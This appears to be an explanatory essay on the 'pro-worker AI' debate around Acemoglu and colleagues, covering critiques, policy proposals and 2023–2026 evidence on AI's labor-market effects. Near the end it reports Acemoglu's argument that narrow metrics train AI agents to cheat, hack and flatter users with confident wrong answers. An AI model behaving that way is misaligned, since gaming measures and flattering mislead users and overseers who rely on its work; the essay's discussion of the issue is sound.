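Gans finds a paradox in the definition. A pro-worker technology must both expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable, but a capability loses scarcity value as more people acquire it. Literate people earned a premium until mass schooling made literacy common. Under that definition, universal education is expertise-leveling and only ambiguously good for workers, which is not how people usually describe it.

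The paradox doesn't apply to truly new work, where capability and scarcity can rise together. US statistical agencies first recognized data scientists as an occupation in 2018, and by 2024 there were 246,000 of them, with median earnings of $113,000. The label "ambiguous" means that some workers lose, but Acemoglu and colleagues say that a technology can fail their test and still be socially desirable.

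The paper's treatment of ride-hailing shows a drawback of this standard. Apps such as Uber let people drive passengers without knowing the streets or holding a taxi license. By the paper's count, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from 288,971 in 2000 to 780,371 in 2018, an increase of 170 percent, although its main text gives "around 60 percent." Average earnings in the occupation fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. The newcomers far outnumbered the existing drivers and evidently preferred this work to their alternatives, yet the paper does not classify ride-hailing as pro-worker. Gans's objection is therefore a strong argument against using the label as a policy goal, because a government that cared about workers as a whole would often want technologies that the label excludes.

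### Demand and the design of the tool

Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that the economy determines how a technology affects workers. A tool can expand workers' capabilities, but whether their expertise then becomes more valuable depends on how much more of the product people buy when it gets cheaper. Fertilizer didn't take over any of farmworkers' tasks, but it raised yields, and because people don't eat much more when food is cheap, demand for farm labor fell.

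The effect on employment depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose a tool raises output per worker by 50 percent, wages stay fixed and the price falls in proportion, by a third. With a constant elasticity ε, sales grow to 1.5^ε times their old level. Each worker produces 1.5 times as much, so employment becomes 1.5^(ε − 1) times what it was. Employment falls by about 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, doesn't change at 1, and rises by about 22 percent at 1.5.

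If workers can't easily leave or enter the trade, the wage adjusts instead. With the same tool, a fixed number of workers and labor as the only cost, the wage falls by a third at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by about 14 percent at 1.5.

The paper already allows for this by calling labor-augmenting technology ambiguous. Tadepalli's argument is a stronger objection to the paper's claim that task-creating technology produces only winners. He cites an essay by David Oks on bank tellers. Cash machines took over part of the tellers' work, but they also increased the demand for branches, which helped teller employment. Teller employment fell later, when the iPhone made mobile banking possible and customers stopped needing branches. The iPhone did not imitate a worker, and Tadepalli thinks it certainly meets the paper's definition. A technology that creates work in one place can always draw spending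 away from another.

Design still matters because it affects what kind of work remains for people. Whatever the demand for flights, an airline that uses the Automator needs someone who can follow instructions, while one that uses the Assistant needs a mechanic. Demand affects how much of that work there is, so calling a tool pro-worker means predicting both the kind and the amount of work that will remain.

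### Tools already in use

Acemoglu and colleagues are often cautious about their own examples. The US patent office has a search tool, More Like This, that finds documents similar to those an examiner has marked as relevant. Searches that used to take hours now take seconds. If examiners use the time for deeper comparisons they could not make before, the tool is pro-worker. If they only do the same work faster, the tool may save labor without making their expertise more valuable.

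Empowerment Companion is an assistant for custodial workers, developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. It suggests cleaning products and techniques, and uses computer vision to check that the worker has finished the job. Amazon Flex is an app that hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two hardly differ technologically, and attribute the difference to intention. They can't say whether employers will eventually use the custodial assistant for surveillance too. This is a serious problem for any agency that wants to buy or subsidize pro-worker AI, because the agency can't tell how an employer will use the software by inspecting it.

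Evidence on pay is also missing. An AI assistant reportedly halved the time that engineers at Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, spend on maintenance reports, but there are no data on its effect on wages. The AI teaching assistant described in the paper, which would suggest lesson plans for small groups of students, does not exist yet. The paper's authors are among the people developing it.

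In the best-documented example, a Chinese delivery platform added a tool that converts between speech and text so that couriers with hearing impairments could phone customers. Chen and co-authors found that it closed the gap in customer ratings between these couriers and others. The tool clearly helped them, but other couriers were already making such calls, so in the paper's own terms it looks more like expertise-leveling than the creation of a new task.

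### The claimed market failures

Tools that make workers more productive should appeal to employers, so the supposed scarcity of these tools needs explaining. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that such tools may be infeasible or less profitable than automation, but find misaligned incentives a more convincing explanation.

One such incentive comes from rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour, her work would be worth $20 in her next-best job, and a machine can replace her for $25. The firm saves $5 an hour by automating, but the worker loses $10. The economy as a whole loses $5, because the machine costs $25 and frees labor worth only $20.

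Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, estimate that automation accounts for 52 percent of the growth in US wage inequality between demographic groups since 1980, and that a fifth of that contribution comes from the loss of rents. They also estimate that automating to remove rents canceled out 60 to 90 percent of automation's productivity gains. The study covers about 500 demographic groups and 49 industries up to 2016, according to Dizikes (2026), in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*. Among the affected groups, losses were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay.

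Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. The leading AI companies have built their expertise and sales around automation software, and tools for workers might compete with their existing products. Start-ups that hope to sell to these companies, or to be bought by them, have reason to build automation software too. The pursuit of AI that surpasses people at everything also pushes developers toward automation.

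Gans doubts that any of this identifies a market failure. Economists could point to pollution as the cost that fossil fuel prices left out, but he sees no clear equivalent for AI. *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, repeats the point and adds that governments know too little to pick the right technologies. Rents partly answer Gans, because a firm counts the whole wage it avoids when it automates a job as a saving, although part of that wage was only a transfer to the worker. But the estimates of this effect cover older kinds of automation and concern which jobs firms automate, not which tools developers neglect.

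The case against developers is weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that if tools for workers would be profitable, competitors should eventually supply them. They also say that there are no authoritative estimates of where AI investment is going, and call their own evidence "anecdotal." Acemoglu sounded more certain at the launch, where he said of task creation that "this is not the direction that AI is going," according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026).

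### Nine policies

Four of the paper's nine proposals concern public purchasing and research:

- use public spending to shape AI in health care and education
- build AI expertise within government
- direct research grants toward AI that works well with people
- award some of the money through competitions with prizes

The government has plenty of leverage in health care and education. Public insurance programs pay for 43 percent of US health care, and public funds cover 92 percent of spending on schools. After a 2009 law offered hospitals incentives to adopt electronic health records, the share that had them rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade. This is good evidence that public money can spread a technology quickly, but weak evidence that officials can recognize one that will raise the value of workers' expertise. Tadepalli argues that they can't, because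 nobody can certify that a tool will have this effect without knowing how the economy will respond to it.

Two proposals would change firms' incentives. One is to tax labor and equipment equally, which the three economists already recommended in 2023. The other is stricter antitrust enforcement, including closer scrutiny of mergers, to make room for companies with different business models.

The remaining three policies concern workers' rights. Workers would get more say over how employers use AI, including limits on surveillance. They would also have more control over their expertise when companies use it to train AI, as firms increasingly do with recordings of their employees' work. Looser licensing rules would let nurse practitioners, for example, take on more of what doctors do.

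Tadepalli considers the proposals on incentives and rights coherent, but thinks they are really redistribution. Gans calls the full set of policies a "laundry list" with no obvious link to a bias in the technology. The criticism fits some proposals better than others. Equal taxes would change which machines are worth buying, so they could affect the direction of technology as well as who gets the money. There are other good reasons for antitrust enforcement, but more competitors might just sell more automation. Licensing reform fits the definition worst because it helps newcomers at the expense of incumbents, which is the reason the paper doesn't count expertise-leveling technology as pro-worker.

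### What governments had adopted by December 2026

California enacted measures close to the proposal on worker voice. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that forbid employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire someone, require them to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, and ban surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Unions had wanted more, as CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) makes clear. The laws limit what employers may do with AI but don't give workers a say in which tools employers choose.

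The federal tax proposal had not become law. In October, the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) still described the tax code as biased against workers. All three economists belong to the center.

Members of Congress had proposed other responses that autumn, mostly to help people who lose their jobs. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax technology companies to pay for a worker fund, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden's bill would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026). A third bill would tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and spend the revenue on areas such as housing construction and child care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill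 would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Such a tax would make AI more expensive relative to labor, but it would apply to the mechanic's Assistant as well as the Automator.

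## What AI has done to work, 2023 to late 2026

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, economists have studied whether generative AI mainly automates work, levels expertise or creates new tasks. They have good evidence of leveling within some jobs. They disagree about whether AI explains weak hiring of young people in certain occupations, and they know little about whether it creates new tasks.

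### Leveling in customer support

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during text chats with customers, and workers could use or ignore them. The staged introduction let the researchers compare workers with and without the assistant over the same period. Access to it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in speed and quality, while the best workers gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it.

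The assistant didn't create new work, since the workers were still answering customers' questions. It had learned from past conversations and passed the habits of the best workers on to beginners, which makes it an expertise-leveling technology. The study covers one company and can't show what happens to pay or employment once a whole industry has such tools. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, point out that a firm may need fewer junior workers if each one produces more. A tool can therefore help every junior worker who has a job while reducing the number of junior jobs.

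### Young workers on US payrolls

The most discussed evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six American workers, to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. Exposure measures how many of an occupation's tasks language models could do or greatly speed up.

Their August 2026 update, which covers data through June 2026, finds no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and base pay has hardly changed.

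Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened*, found that young workers' employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations after November 2022 and grew by about 10 percent in the others. The 19 percent figure is the relative gap between the two groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). It is not the share of young workers' jobs that AI has destroyed, since roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

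Several details point to AI as a cause. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and it was flat or rising where they use it to complement their work. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models reproduce well. Experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge acquired through practice. The gap remains after excluding technology firms or controlling for rising interest rates and remote work.

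The economists still call their findings descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it opened before generative AI came into wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the economists set up the analysis.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap in employment after controlling for remote work, but remote work is harder to rule out than their result suggests. Gan (2026) reports in *Execution and Evaluation* that Lambert and Schindler found the occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. When Lambert and Schindler included both factors in an analysis of hiring, the link between AI exposure and hiring shrank sharply and often disappeared. This is hard to reconcile with the result from Brynjolfsson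 and colleagues, who trace the employment gap to hiring.

Gan's own study suggests the trend may be longer. It scores 19,265 task descriptions by how much they involve execution (producing a first version) as opposed to evaluation (judging whether a result is correct). White-collar occupations heavy in execution grew more slowly in every period since 2012, with no shift in the trend after 2022. However, this comparison uses total employment by occupation, so it could miss a change limited to the hiring of young people.

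Hosseini and Lichtinger studied the résumés of about 65 million US workers and identified companies that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their operations. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at these companies fell by about 9 percent relative to other companies, again through slower hiring, while the trend in senior employment did not change. But companies choose when to adopt AI, and those that did may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

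### How researchers classify AI use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues rely on the Anthropic Economic Index to separate automating from complementary uses of AI. The index draws on millions of conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude and matches them to tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. An AI model then sorts the conversations by how the user and Claude interact. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a whole task, or returns only to report errors until the result works. It counts as augmentation if the user refines a draft with Claude, asks for an explanation or has Claude check finished work.

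These labels describe conversations, and either kind can raise or lower wages. An engineer who has Claude write a routine report is automating a task, but she may become more valuable if this frees her to do harder work, as happened to the accounting clerks who kept their jobs. A tenant who asks Claude to explain a lease is learning, which counts as augmentation, but may no longer need a lawyer. The index sorts conversations by task and has no data on the user's occupation, so the tenant's question can count as legal work. The labels also don't measure how much more of a service people buy when it gets cheaper.

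The labels don't depend on what happens to employment, so the link between automating use and falling employment is a real finding. But counting the conversations under each label can't establish whether AI is mostly good or bad for workers.

### Denmark

In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that AI chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours. Their paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys about chatbots to government data on both. The first version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, surveyed in late 2023 and 2024. Most employers had adopted chatbots, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Yet the study could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent after two years, including for intensive users and people early in their careers.

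The Danish study compares workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with those that did not. If every employer in an occupation cut hiring, including those that had not adopted AI, this comparison would not show it. The American study compares occupations, so its results would reflect such a change, but they would also reflect anything else that happened to those occupations. The Danish study is therefore better at isolating the effect of adopting AI, and it is good evidence that chatbots had not transformed pay or hours where people used them. It provides little evidence about agents, which are AI systems that carry out work in many steps by using other software.

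### Job postings and agents

Agents spread quickly after the Danish surveys. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of AI models, handles about 2 percent of the tokens that AI models process worldwide. Agentic use, in which the model calls on other software, grew from 8.5 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in September 2025 to 76.8 percent a year later, according to *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026). OpenRouter's total tokens also grew more than twentyfold, so agentic use increased about 200-fold.

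Borri and colleagues wanted to know whether companies more exposed to agents had cut back on hiring. Since they couldn't observe how much each company used agents, they inferred its exposure from stock prices with the equation

*r* = α + β*F* + γ*m* + ε

Here *r* is the company's weekly stock return and *m* is the whole market's, both minus a safe interest rate, and *F* is the weekly growth in agentic tokens. A company has a high β if, in weeks when agentic use grows fast, its shares tend to do better than the market's movements would predict. The economists estimated β over 26 weeks at a time and compared it with later job postings, using 34.8 million US postings from 1,784 listed companies.

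When a company's exposure (β) was one standard deviation higher, its job postings grew by 2.11 percent less over the next six months and 3.20 percent less over nine. The economists also held each company's β at its value just before Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code, on September 29, 2025. More and less exposed companies had followed similar trends until then. Over the following six months, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with 4.73 percent lower growth in postings. The slowdown was concentrated in jobs below senior level. Postings that expected applicants to use AI tools changed little, and advertised wages did not fall.

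The timing makes this the strongest evidence so far that agents reduce demand for junior workers, but it is indirect because β measures how investors react to the growth of agents. Companies with a higher β were later more likely to mention agents on earnings calls, but only by about 1.5 percentage points per standard deviation of β. A company can also post fewer vacancies without reducing its workforce.

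Ando and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Rost and Stephany, found that online job postings from 110 economies fell in relative terms for occupations exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release. The decline was not significantly larger for junior positions, so the American pattern may not be general.

Rost and Stephany ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. One group read that the tasks were standardized, and a second group read that they required judgment and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee. This supports the view that the type of task matters more than a worker's age.

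Before the experiment, the same managers said they expected AI to lead them to hire fewer junior employees over the next two years and, to a lesser extent, fewer experienced ones. The researchers had predicted that AI would increase the hiring of experienced workers. The managers' answers are stated intentions, but they count against the idea that employers already see AI as a reason to employ more experts.

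### New tasks, but little sign of new occupations

Employers have given workers some new tasks. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* reports new responsibilities in producing content with AI, overseeing its output and integrating it into other systems. Some workers who adopted chatbots moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to affect average earnings. The new tasks look like the beginning of a reinstatement effect, though they had not raised pay. It is unclear whether they require scarce expertise or are simply added to existing jobs.

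American employers have been rewriting jobs too. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used language models to identify the tasks in a sample of 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025 and judge whether AI could greatly speed up each task. The share of such tasks in postings fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, shifts in hiring toward jobs where these tasks make up less of the work explain 52 percent of the decline, and changes in the tasks within similar jobs explain 39.5 percent. The rest comes from the two happening together.

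A job posting with fewer tasks that AI can do might include new work, or just more of the old work that AI can't do yet. The study doesn't distinguish between the two, and it can't show that AI caused the changes. The companies in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study advertised for people to integrate AI, which is a clearer case of new work. Junior employment fell at the same companies. The advertisements are direct evidence that such jobs exist, but not of how many people have them or whether displaced juniors could fill them.

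None of these studies measures employment in occupations that AI created. It may be too early to do so, since official statistics recognize new occupations only after many people are already doing the work. Their absence from the data is therefore weak evidence that AI creates none. But without such data, the most important part of the case for pro-worker AI, that it can create new occupations, still rests mainly on evidence from older technologies.

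### Is AI more useful as a collaborator?

Acemoglu and colleagues think AI's potential as a collaborator is as transformative as its capacity to automate, and "currently underexploited." They argue that AI could extend human judgment and help people learn faster. Much of this argument depends on AI being unreliable on its own, so that a person and AI working together do better than either would alone.

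Acemoglu set out this premise in a July 2026 essay, available in Chinese in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He wrote that AI is far from reliable or general enough to automate whole jobs, and expected it to be able to take over less than 5 percent of work within ten years. People reason from a few examples and learn from each other, while AI finds patterns in huge amounts of data, so he thought it made more sense to combine the two. He also expected adoption to be slow. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program, was 95 percent accurate in 1997, but consumers gained little from speech recognition for two decades.

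The premise has become weaker in software. By late 2026, AI agents often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A company can therefore delegate a whole piece of work to an agent, which goes well beyond using AI to suggest replies to a support worker.

Work that requires more judgment may be different. The German managers in Rost and Stephany's experiment considered human oversight of AI's output more important when the tasks were complex, though only by 0.15 points. Their opinions don't measure how well AI does the work.

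Even where people still add something, a company may need far fewer of them. If agents draft ten reports and one person corrects them, AI assists that person but replaces most of the others who used to write reports. A proper test of the premise would compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, including the cost of each.

When AI speeds up only part of a process, the other parts can hold it back. In software, someone still has to decide what is worth building and check that it works. In an example from Gan's model, automated tests can check 20 percent of the output and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60 percent gets checked. If AI doubles the output and the staff stays the same, people can check only a quarter of the rest, and the total falls to 40 percent. Something like this may be happening at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Gan reports that papers there have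 received about four reviews each since 2021, but that since 2022 reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident. AI may not be the cause of these changes.

Where automated tests can't check everything, checking is scarce and people who can evaluate work become more valuable, which favors the collaborator premise. If people learn to evaluate work by first doing it themselves, companies that stop hiring juniors will eventually run short of evaluators. Gan notes that this prediction remains untested, because the shortage would appear only when the juniors not hired today would have become senior.

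### The dispute over Acemoglu's forecasts

Acemoglu's forecast of AI's economic effect also rests on his view of its limits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity, or output for given amounts of labor and capital, by about 0.55 percent over a decade. The forecast comes from a 2024 paper, which multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving in those tasks. If AI affects 5 percent of tasks and saves 15 percent on each, which is close to what Acemoglu assumed, productivity rises by 0.75 percent. He then lowered his estimate because he expected AI to do less well on harder tasks.

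The forecast is very sensitive to the share of tasks AI affects and the average savings on those tasks, and more capable AI would raise both. If AI affected 20 percent of tasks and saved 30 percent on them, the gain would be 6 percent. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different assumptions and reached a very different conclusion.

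In August 2026 The Economist attacked this forecast in a broad critique of Acemoglu's work. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*, he has conceded that he missed "agentic AI," an important omission given how quickly agents spread. In a letter to the magazine, he called the article hostile, weak and in bad faith, as Il Post's *L'“Economist” contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026) reports. Even a defense of him, Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), called his proposals "all too vague."

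In the autumn, Acemoglu (2026) offered a different reason to expect AI to remain unreliable. *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* argues that AI companies are creating "distorted intelligence" by training models to score well on narrow measures such as completed tasks and user approval, which teaches them to cheat or to give wrong answers with confidence. Acemoglu would confine the models to clearly defined areas such as legal work. If he is right, more training of this kind could make AI more capable without making it dependable enough to work alone. He presents this as a suspicion that can't be confirmed because the models are too complex.

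In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) replies that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted. He objects that confining AI to safe areas would hold back experiments and start-ups. He thinks people can learn to manage AI's distortions as they manage each other's. His objection matters for work because nobody can say in advance which jobs AI will be useful in. Acemoglu's limits would prevent some experiments that might produce the new tasks he wants.

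### If AI works better alone

If AI eventually did most work better alone than with a person, companies would have a good reason to automate even without any bias in the tax code or in Silicon Valley. The claim that they neglect profitable tools for workers would no longer hold. Creating new tasks would also help workers less, because machines would soon take over those tasks.

The argument about rents would still hold in a weaker form. In the earlier example, replacing a $30-an-hour worker with a $25 machine cost the economy $5 an hour, because her work was worth only $20 in her next-best job. If better AI cuts the machine's cost to $10, the economy gains $10 an hour from replacing her, but she still loses $10. Slowing automation would then reduce output to protect her pay, and compensating her might be cheaper. If AI also reduced the value of her next-best job to $5, she would lose $25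 an hour, and replacing her would again cost the economy $5.
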